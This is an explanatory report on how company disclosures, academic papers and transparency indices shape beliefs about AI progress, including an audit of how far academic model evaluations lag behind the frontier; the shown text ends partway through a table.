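# How academic and industry information environments shape public and policymaker beliefs about AI progress

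## How does news of AI progress reach people outside the companies?

The public learns about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly from companies and universities. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build most of the leading AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, and announce what those models can do. University researchers write most of the papers about AI, including papers that test the companies' products. Most reporters, officials and members of the public never examine a model systematically, so they rely on these sources or on somebody who has read them.

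AI companies know more than anyone else about their own models, including relevant facts that outsiders cannot observe or check. Economists call this information asymmetry. It is greatest for models that a company is still testing or using internally. The term "frontier model", which means one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, therefore needs a qualifier to show whether it includes unreleased models, since the best model in existence may not be available to buy.

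### What companies and universities publish

A company usually presents a new model in a blog post, often with a demonstration, and at about the same time publishes a system card, its own report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. Much of the evidence in both documents is benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs to fix, for scoring and comparing models. Scores depend partly on elicitation, the settings and effort that testers use to draw out what a model can do. The settings include how long the model may reason before answering, whether it can search the web or run code, and the wording of the instructions. A company that has spent months with its model may get a much higher score than a professor who types the same questions into the free version, even if neither makes a mistake.

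University researchers publish peer-reviewed papers and preprints, which are papers posted online before, or without, peer review. In peer review, a journal or conference sends the manuscript to other specialists, who can ask for changes or recommend rejection. Many AI papers appear first as preprints and later in a peer-reviewed version. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024. About 124,000 of these appeared in journals and 62,500 in preprint repositories.

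Outsiders give academic papers particular credit. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) trace academic authority to shared scholarly practices such as peer review, openness about methods, and independence from commercial and political power. Academic claims earn trust because others can contest them. Closed commercial models make this harder because outside scientists cannot inspect the training data or design, and so cannot fully verify results that depend on them. Peer review is also under strain. Chesterman and Loy warn that papers written with AI assistance could overwhelm reviewers, and they report that some publishers now limit daily submissions.

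By Stanford HAI's count, universities accounted for 68.1% of 2024 AI publications with known author affiliations, and companies for 11.5%. Anyone who measures AI research by counting papers will conclude that universities do most of it.

### Who builds the leading models

Counting models gives nearly the opposite result. Stanford HAI uses a list of "notable" models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Epoch AI selects models for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates, among other criteria. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies built 87 (91.6%), companies and universities together built five, and a university alone built one. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) points out that Epoch AI found no notable academic models for 2024.

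The list was selected by hand and is not meant to be a census. Its models vary widely in ability because a model can qualify through citations alone. It also omits systems that companies use internally and have never described, so the figure understates what companies keep to themselves. These limitations don't threaten the basic finding, because a ratio of 87 to one leaves a lot of room for error.

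### Why the two sources separated

Companies have long done research. Chesterman and Loy mention Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory that contributed to at least nine Nobel Prizes, mostly in partnership with universities. In AI, companies and universities did comparable amounts of research until the early 2000s, according to Eastwood's *Study*, an article for MIT's business school. The article is about a 2023 paper in the journal *Science*, in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how the balance then changed. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* restates their results. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, companies, alone or with university partners, had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% of the time in 2022.

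Money for computing power explains much of the change. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running together, which few universities can afford. In 2021 the average company model for recognising images was 29 times larger than the average academic one, as Brookings reports, and Canada's public computing service for researchers could meet only about 20% of the demand for such chips. US federal agencies outside defence allocated about $1.5 billion to AI that year. Google spent about the same amount in 2019 on one subsidiary, DeepMind.

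Those figures now look small. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public records on about 500 machines that can train large models. The most powerful in 2019 was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by the company xAI, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Companies' share of the computing performance in the dataset rose from 40% to 80% between 2019 and 2025, and the public share fell below 20%. Performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for public ones. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance doubles about every two years. The records cover only 10–20% of world capacity because owners report unevenly, but Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative.

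Governments have begun to buy computing power for academics. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. This computing power is useful for many kinds of study, but it is not enough for a university to train a rival to a leading commercial model. An earlier plan for the full resource put its cost at $2.6 billion over six years, well under half the price of Colossus.

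AI researchers also moved to companies. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went to companies, and by 2020 the share was nearly 70%. Companies' hiring of AI professors from US computer science departments grew eightfold after 2006. In Stanford HAI's data for the United States and Canada, the company share of new PhDs peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024 (or to 62.75%, counting graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in other situations). The share fell because university hiring rose from 79 to 145 new PhDs, while company hiring rose only from 280 to 288. Universities can evidently still recruit new PhDs. But these figures leave out established professors who move to companies, and taking a university job does not give a new PhD access to companies' unreleased models.

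Other sciences manage a similar imbalance of resources by dividing the work. Thompson explained to Eastwood that in pharmaceuticals, universities can identify new drug targets at reasonable cost, and companies pay for the clinical trials. AI has no such natural boundary, because much basic research takes place on the same large models that companies sell. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT and similar systems, as basic research in 2017, and companies put it into their models almost at once. Academics who cannot work with the largest models therefore lose touch with some of the basic science as well as the engineering.

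Universities still publish research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers on these models to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 companies. Google and Microsoft had the most papers of any institution, but the averages were similar, at 8.72 papers per company and 7.93 per academic institution.

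Academic and industry researchers seem to work together less than expected. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) analyses AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025 and finds a suppressed level of academic–industry collaboration, with an index value below 1. It leaves open whether the two groups are also drifting towards different research topics. Companies' presence among the year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This would fit with companies holding back more of their important work, and Stanford HAI finds that they have become less transparent. However, recent papers are still accumulating citations, so the count may change.

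### The channels

Besides company statements and academic papers, information about AI progress comes from external evaluators, which test developers' models. These include METR, a non-profit research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Company staff also brief politicians and officials in private, and many people form a view by using a chatbot.

| Channel | Who controls it | Who checks it | Whom it reaches |
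|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement | The company | Company staff; outsiders can test the model once it is on sale | Customers, investors, reporters, and through them the public |
| System card | The company | Company staff, sometimes with results from external evaluators | Researchers, specialist reporters, some officials |
| Preprint | Its authors | Any reader, after posting | Researchers, and reporters and commentators who follow the field |
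| Journal article | Its authors and the journal's editors | Peer reviewers, before publication | Researchers, expert advisers, sometimes the press |
| External evaluation | The evaluator, on terms of access that it agrees with the company | The evaluator's staff; few others have the access to repeat the tests | Governments, companies, researchers, specialist reporters |
| Press report | Reporters and editors | Editors, and any outside experts the reporter calls | The general public, politicians |
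| Private briefing | The company, or the official who asks for it | Usually nobody outside the room | Ministers, legislators, civil servants |
| Personal use of a chatbot | The user, within the versions and limits that the company offers | The user, in subjects he or she knows | The user, and friends and colleagues |

Companies have some control over most of these channels, including several that look independent. Academics who test a commercial model can use only the versions the company offers. A reporter who wants to know about an unreleased model has to ask the company or find an employee willing to talk. Journal articles get the strongest independent checking, but they take the longest to appear, and the models they cover may be old by then.

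More people learn about AI progress by using AI than could learn about it from any research paper. The directors of the AI Index, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), put adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at nearly 53% of the population within three years. In a 2025 survey of university students in 15 countries by the education company Chegg, reproduced by Stanford HAI, 80% had used it for their studies, twice the share in 2023. First-hand experience protects people from some exaggeration of both AI's abilities and its failings, but it is limited to one product, one price plan and the questions the user happened to ask. Someone who tried a free chatbot two years ago and gave up may still be judging the whole field by it. Even professionals can have this problem. Chesterman and Loy note that researchers at poorer institutions often depend on free or older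 models.

Information can also change as it passes from one channel to another. Epoch AI's model count for 2025 is a small example. The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that industry produced over 90% of "notable AI models", and it includes a warning about how Epoch AI chose them. The report's overview page uses "notable frontier models" instead. Someone who reads only the overview would reasonably take the figure to describe the world's most capable systems, a narrower group than the one Epoch AI counted. The mistake does little harm here, because companies dominate both groups.

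### How fast, and what kind of thing?

People who follow AI news form beliefs about how fast AI capabilities are advancing and about what kind of thing AI is, whether a tool, an elaborate imitation of human writing, or something that reasons and pursues goals. They often treat these as one question, but a person can change their mind about one without changing their mind about the other. A programmer may watch models take over more of her work every few months and still regard them as statistical software. Her neighbour may think progress is slow but still expect the machines to end up with minds.

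Early in 2026, Chesterman and Loy discussed a debate about whether AI might solve open problems concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Some mathematicians value such problems mainly for the new concepts people invent while solving them, and would find a correct proof unsatisfying if it lacked that kind of explanation. Two mathematicians could then agree that a machine had proved a theorem, which is a fact about capability, but disagree about whether it had done mathematics in the sense they care about.

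Beliefs about the pace of AI progress need measurements of successive models at known dates, with comparable elicitation. Beliefs about the kind of ability models have need experiments on how a model arrives at its answers and whether its skill survives when the task changes. A score from a two-year-old model describes the state of the art two years ago, but a finding about how that model works may still hold for its successors if they share the relevant design. Researchers need to test whether it does.

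Experts also disagree about more than the speed of AI progress. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers at leading companies and at universities, whose differences went beyond optimism and pessimism, including how they weigh evidence and which risks they consider. Surveys can hide such differences. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but survey respondents asked when it will arrive must each decide what would count as AGI, so two people who expect exactly the same systems in 2030 can give answers decades apart.

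## What do AI companies publish, and what do they withhold?

To judge how fast AI is progressing, outsiders need to know what went into each new model and how its developer tested it. AI companies used to publish much of this. The largest now publish a lot about how a finished model behaves but very little about how they built it.

### From open papers to closed models

For most of the 2010s, technology companies published AI research much as universities did. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* describes how the companies attracted academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. University researchers then built on what the companies published. Google's transformer paper came out of this arrangement.

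OpenAI departed from the custom in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and false news, so it published a paper on GPT-2's design and size but released only a small version of the model. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages while it looked for signs of misuse, and released the full model that November.

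When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, paying customers could use the model at once, but the technical report left out its size, the hardware and computing power used to build it, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving these out. It also published a system card that described at length GPT-4's risks and the measures OpenAI had taken against them.

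ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, set off a race to turn AI research into products. Semafor reported that leading companies had begun asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and put a six-month embargo on some of them. A company can release a new model in six months, so outsiders who read an embargoed paper may be learning about methods that DeepMind has already improved on.

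Publication counts partly support this account. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, but output also fell noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Commercial secrecy is unlikely to explain the universities' declines. Some of the decline may come from how the database records recent papers.

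### Scoring companies on transparency

A more direct measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other American universities have run since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about whether a company has disclosed a particular fact about its flagship model. Each yes earns one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its testing, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

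Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for material they had missed. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then make corrections or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the process. The Index also rewards disclosure rather than good conduct. A developer that does not know how much energy its training used can still earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does.

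The average score on the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, scored 72 and 66. The best-known American developers came in the middle, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI tied for last place, with scores of 14 each.

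The averages by topic in Wan and colleagues' results show where companies are most secretive:

| Topic | Examples of what the indicators ask for | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | Size, languages, subject areas | 15% |
| Usage data | How much people use the model, where, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power | Amount, hardware, energy, water, emissions | 26% |
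| Impact | Main products, business customers, government contracts | 29% |
| Acquisition of training data | Main sources, licences, pay of the people who write or label data | 31% |
| Risks | Risks considered, tests for them, outside testers | 32% |
| Capabilities | Abilities that the company trained for, test results, code for repeating the tests | 40% |
| Acceptable use policy | What users may not do, and how the company enforces the rules | 69% |
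| Downstream mitigations | Safeguards in products and for other developers | 75% |

AI companies score best for publishing documents that customers and lawyers need anyway, and worst for disclosing what goes into their models and what happens after people start using them.

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well by recalling the answers, so without this information, outsiders cannot tell how much of an improvement in scores reflects greater ability.

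Companies disclose almost as little about costs. Only IBM and Writer said what they had spent on their flagship models. IBM estimated a total of about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run (the main stretch of training) and twice that for data processing. If the leading developers divide their spending in a similar way, an estimate based only on the final run would miss most of the cost, but they do not publish the figures needed to check this.

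### Did companies really become less transparent in 2025?

Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the test, so the fall in the average does not mean that companies disclosed nearly a third less than the year before. Nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging older ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by saying vaguely that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

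The Index also added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which account for a large part of the drop. They averaged 21.5 points, while the other nine averaged 49. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies the project contacted agreed to prepare reports, down from 74% in 2024. A company that writes its own report can reveal facts that no researcher could find, and companies that did so scored about twice as high as those that did not. Part of that difference is probably because those companies were more open to begin with.

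Six companies have received scores in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | Fell by 5 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | Fell by 6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | Fell by 2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | Fell by 14 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | Fell by 29 |

All six lost points in 2025, but their average was still 43, up from 36 in 2023. Stricter indicators could explain the small declines at Amazon, Anthropic and Google, but are a less convincing explanation for Meta and OpenAI, which led this group in 2023 and came last in 2025.

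The best evidence that companies have become less open is information they once disclosed and later withheld. In 2024 AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and published figures for computing power, energy and emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these for its newer model. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta described prohibited model behaviour in its technical report for Llama 2 but published no technical report for Llama 4. Changes in scoring cannot explain these omissions, but the examples do not show how much disclosure fell overall. The 2025 edition covers models that were current in May of that year. The companies have since replaced those models, and new disclosure laws may have changed what they publish.

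### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

The reason companies give most openly for withholding information is competition. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic told the Index that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. This is economically plausible. Celina Zhao's 2026 article in *Science*, reproduced by the blog Roughly Daily, quotes Nur Ahmed, who helped measure industry's growing share of AI research. Ahmed points out that a drug company can patent a discovery and then publish it safely, while AI companies have learned that they gain little from disclosing technical advances. The standard example is the transformer. Google patented parts of it, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, doubts that anyone pays Google to use them.

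The developers whose models probably used the most computing power, according to Epoch AI's estimates, disclosed the least about that computing power. Companies also publish flattering information more readily than awkward information. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time.

Wan and colleagues nevertheless think that companies' own choices matter more than any industry-wide pressure, because the scores vary so widely. IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's score is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are few secrets in a $10 million model that OpenAI or Google would want, and IBM sells to businesses that ask where a model's data came from. DeepSeek is a better test because its R1 model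 competed with leading American ones. DeepSeek disclosed the hardware and duration of R1's final training run and earned 44% of the points for computing power, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned none. This suggests that a company can reveal such facts and remain competitive, although DeepSeek's overall score was only 32.

The safety argument is sound for some kinds of information. Google warned in its response to the Index that disclosures about training data could help with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in sources that a developer is likely to use. A list of those sources would make the attack easier. It is harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing how much water a data centre uses or how many people use a chatbot. Google also argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and data, might help "bad actors"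 to reconstruct its approach, but in the same answer it put more weight on trade secrets. Eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, did disclose how they protect their models from theft, which is among the most sensitive security matters the Index covers.

In 2019, OpenAI published a description of a model that people might misuse but withheld the model itself. When it began selling access to GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's description secret. Concealing GPT-4's size could slow competitors, and so might delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it could not stop a customer from misusing the model. Secrecy also does not slow the company that keeps the secret. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Zhao that AI research, whether published or not, risks accelerating models that could make cyberattacks much worse.

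Companies also have a legal motive for withholding information, which they mention less often. Many are fighting copyright lawsuits over their training data, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A public list of sources would help future plaintiffs. Of the 13 companies, only IBM said which licensed data it had used, though the press has reported many licensing deals. Strauss and colleagues make a similar point about records of how people use AI products. These can contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, so a company that shared them with researchers would risk lawsuits.

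### Start-ups that publish no papers

The Index covers large developers and a few prominent smaller ones. *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a July 2026 preprint, covers a much wider group. John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research works, and his colleagues identified 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that had existed between 1998 and 2025. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, positions that usually go to the people who did most of the work or led it.

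The companies studied produced 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints, but more than half of the companies had none. Together they accounted for about one in 1,000 AI papers in 2025, according to Zhao's article in Roughly Daily. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which had roughly 4,500 employees, only eight researchers had written five or more qualifying papers.

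Ioannidis asks how anyone can judge whether such companies' claims are real and reproducible. In 2015, he was the first to draw public attention to the lack of peer-reviewed studies from Theranos, the blood-testing start-up that turned out to be a fraud. But customers can test a chatbot themselves once it is on sale, whereas Theranos patients had no easy way to check a blood result. The concern is more serious for claims about training, safety precautions or unreleased models.

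The preprint's method leaves out much of what AI companies make public. It covers only start-ups, so it counts no papers from Google or Meta, although Google publishes more research on foundation models than almost any other institution. It also excludes papers without a company employee as first or last author, as well as the blog posts, web-only technical reports and system cards in which AI companies now announce much of their work. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, calls this shift the "blogification" of research. The omission can be large. Strauss and colleagues found none of Anthropic's work in OpenAlex, a large open database of research papers, and had to collect it from the company's website. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted 62 papers and research posts.

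Many of the 317 companies probably do not develop large models. Wan and colleagues contacted only 23 companies when they looked for prominent developers around the world. The preprint is therefore good evidence that AI start-ups as a class contribute little to the scientific literature, but much weaker evidence about how secretive the leading developers are. Ghosh thinks the important question for both groups is whether they release enough code, data or model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) for others to check their work, not how many papers they publish. Chinese start-ups do better on such releases and also publish more papers. In July 2026 one of them, Moonshot AI, released the weights of Kimi K3, among the strongest open models at the time. But releasing weights does not guarantee other kinds of openness, as the low Index scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta show.

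### Which safety topics do companies study?

Companies still publish influential research on safety. Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety made up 16% of company papers, after adjustment for shared authorship, and 12% of university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities in the study.

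Most of the companies' safety research concerns models before release. Much of it is on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend, and on testing and evaluation. Universities do far more of the influential work on bias, such as systematic errors linked to race, gender or income. The researchers found only four papers, from companies and universities combined, on the moderation and filtering that AI products use to block harmful content.

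They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to problems that arise when people use AI in the real world. After adjustment, the universities had 53 papers on misinformation, 53 on medical uses and 36 on finance, while the companies had eight, nine and nine. The universities had 16 papers on behavioural problems, including persuasion and sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), and the companies had six. None of those 22 papers dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

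Universities neglected high-risk topics almost as much as companies did, according to figures from Strauss and colleagues, who accuse companies of severe neglect and suspect commercial motives. Together, these topics made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which includes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors, while universities published 28, even though companies published less than half as many papers overall. Companies were well behind on misinformation and medicine, but the two groups devoted about the same share of their papers to behavioural problems. The keyword search will have missed papers that use other words, and the language model that sorted papers into topics will have made some mistakes.

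Universities publish little on these subjects partly because companies hold the conversation logs, safety incident reports and internal test results. Academics have to work from press reports, public tests and a few collections of chat logs, some of them old.

### What companies disclose and universities cannot

Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, which contain some of the most detailed safety information that companies publish. A developer can use them to report tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities, that it ran before release, when most academics have no access to the model. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also published measurements of how well their safeguards worked. A university team can attack a model after release and report which attacks succeed, but it usually cannot compare the model with and without the developer's safeguards.

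Companies can also study their customers on a scale that no university could match. Anthropic has published findings from a million conversations with its chatbot Claude and an analysis of the economic tasks people use it for. It has separately described criminals using Claude for recruitment fraud and malware, and political operators using it to run networks of fake accounts. OpenAI added a document on sensitive conversations to its GPT-5 system card that covers effects on users' mental health. This is close to the subject that Strauss and colleagues found missing from research papers, so counting only papers can understate how much companies disclose.

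Companies also publish some environmental figures, but coverage is patchy. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) rates Meta as the most open developer on emissions from training and Google as the most open on emissions from use. Google publishes energy and emissions per prompt for its Gemini apps but leaves out training. For Llama 3.3, Meta reported 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the local electricity supply, but effectively zero after counting the renewable energy it bought.

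Companies also choose what to report in their system cards. IBM was the only one of the 13 to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat. Google and OpenAI earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Companies can also report less detail for a newer model than for an older one. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI explained how its reviewers and automated systems detected abuse, investigated suspicious traffic, and warned, suspended or banned users. Wan and colleagues found much less about this in the card for o3, a later model. In the passage they quote, OpenAI says only that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the company's rules.

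## How far behind current models is academic research?

Academics can test models themselves to check some of what companies leave out. But the models may be out of date by the time the paper appears. The gap between the models a study tests and frontier models is called evaluation lag.

Researchers can measure this lag in time or in capability. The results can differ, because a small, cheap model released last week may be less capable than a large one from last year. Three attempts to measure the lag appeared in 2026. All three leave out unreleased models, so they underestimate how far academics are behind companies' best models.

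### An audit of 18,574 papers

The largest attempt to measure this lag is *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). They searched the OpenAlex database for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that mentioned large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) or well-known products such as ChatGPT. From 112,303 candidates, they kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. These papers cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, plus a large group from other fields.

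Gringras and Salahshoor used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the papers' titles and abstracts, and the full text where available (4,766 papers). As a check, two people separately coded a sample by hand. They agreed well on most questions, but their agreement on which model a paper mainly tested fell below the minimum set in advance. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to stop and fix the method if this happened, and they admit that they did not. They now use a mechanical rule instead, scoring each paper by the most capable model it tested, which is generous to papers that test several models.

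The study compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best publicly available model on the day of the test, minus the score of the best model in the paper. For example, a paper whose best model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested when GPT-4 was the best model available, would have a gap of 12.63 points.

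Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate a gap for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of model ability, a little less than the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Gaps for the middle half of papers ranged from about 1 to 17 points, and 17% of papers had no gap because they tested the best public model of the time. The median was lowest in scientific reasoning, at about 3 points, and highest in education, at nearly 13. Papers also trailed the frontier on two other scales of model ability, so the finding does not depend on how Epoch AI builds its index.

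The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in papers must have improved by roughly 8 points a year as academics switched to better ones. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers published in early 2026.

### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts, which they measure separately and do not add up.

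In 983 papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or older, and the median gap was 29 points. However, only about 200 papers from those years named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others gave the model only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted in their audit as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT several times, so some of these researchers probably tested something newer. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the model from the date, the median gap for all papers fell only to 9.01 points, so the vague label makes little difference for the typical paper, though it matters a lot for the papers with the largest gaps.

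Researchers may also choose a cheaper version of a model when a more capable one is available. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers where a better model from the same family was available and had come out within 90 days of the one tested. The median difference was 12.63 points, but this is the weakest number in the audit. In 2,588 of the papers, the comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI gives GPT-4's release date as one day earlier, which would disqualify that pair and reduce the median to 8.54. On one of the alternative scales, the median difference is zero. The calculation also includes only papers where a better version existed, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

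Papers also often omit the settings used to test a model. Many recent models have a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off. Among 524 full texts on these models, only 111 (21.2%) reported whether reasoning was on. In abstracts, the figure was 2.2%. Among full texts on models that could use tools, such as web search, only 5.6% reported whether the model had access to them. When a paper omits these details and reports a poor result, readers cannot tell whether the model was incapable of the task or the researchers had turned off something it needed. But the omission does not prove that the test was bad, since the researchers may have used good settings without reporting them.

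Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs to fix. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine successive downgrades to the model and its settings, including using an older model and removing reasoning and tools, would reduce this to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements, and in all three the model changed along with the setting. The example makes a large drop in score plausible, but it does not estimate the drop in a typical paper.

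### Do papers claim too much?

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. Testing an old model would do little harm if every paper instead made clear which model its conclusions applied to. The estimate is corrected for mistakes that DeepSeek made on the hand-coded sample. It would be 50.2% using only one coder's judgements and 58.6% using only the other's. The odds that an abstract generalises in this way rose by 23% with each year of publication.

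Some of these general claims are reasonable. A researcher who has tested a dozen leading models has better grounds for a general claim about AI than one who has tested only GPT-3.5, but the audit counts both the same way. A stricter measure counts only papers with all three of these problems: a gap of at least 12 points, weak or unreported settings, and a general conclusion about AI without a comparison with human performance. In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of papers met this definition, and 36.8% met a looser one.

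Papers with negative conclusions about AI do not appear to test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions do. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for such a gap to test what they call the valence hypothesis, a version of the suspicion that sceptical researchers pick weak models. After allowing for field, year and journal, they found that the models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier (95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away). The data are therefore compatible with no difference, and any tendency for negative papers to test models further behind is probably tiny.

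DeepSeek's labels for positive and negative conclusions matched the human ones slightly less well than the plan required, and the analysis left out a planned control for the type of institution where the authors worked. Despite these weaknesses, the result gives no support to the suspicion that sceptics choose worse models.

Negative findings go out of date more easily than positive ones, even when they come from models of the same age. A leading model from 2026 can probably do a task that a 2023 model could do, but it may or may not succeed at one that the 2023 model failed.

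### Why the test date matters

To calculate the gap, Gringras and Salahshoor needed to know when researchers ran their tests, because the best available models keep changing. But only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date, and for most of the other papers they had only the abstract. Where they had no date, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

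A paper can be out of date on publication because writing and publishing took a long time or because the researchers tested an old model. Suppose a paper published in December tested a model released in January. If the researchers ran the test in February, the model may have been the best available, and nearly all the lag comes from writing and publishing. If they ran it in November, they chose a model that newer ones had already overtaken.

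The audit's main estimate, the median gap, depends heavily on when researchers are assumed to have run their tests. If they ran them on the day of publication, the gap would be 14.84 points. If they ran them a year earlier, it would be 3.83. The gap grows under every assumption that Gringras and Salahshoor tried, although under one of them it grows by only 1.83 points a year.

The real test dates may be earlier than assumed, because the 180 days approximate the typical time from submission to publication and leave out the time researchers spend analysing and writing up their results. In the 746 papers that stated a usable test date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

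However, those 746 papers may not be typical. Researchers who record their test dates may also be more careful in other ways, such as in choosing a model. Medical papers stated a date far more often than papers about coding. The full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain also came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, when the gap was smaller. Papers were probably behind the frontier when researchers ran the tests, but the gap could be considerably smaller than 10.45 points.

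### How many months is that?

The growth rate of the ECI gives a rough conversion from points to time. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier Epoch estimate was about 15. At those rates, a gap of 10.45 points means that the median paper tested a model about as good as the best public model of eight to nine months earlier.

Readers see the results even later. The table adds the six months that Gringras and Salahshoor assume between testing and publication, plus a hypothetical year between the paper's publication and its citation in a government report.

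| Source of the lag | Using the median for all papers | Using the median for papers that state a test date |
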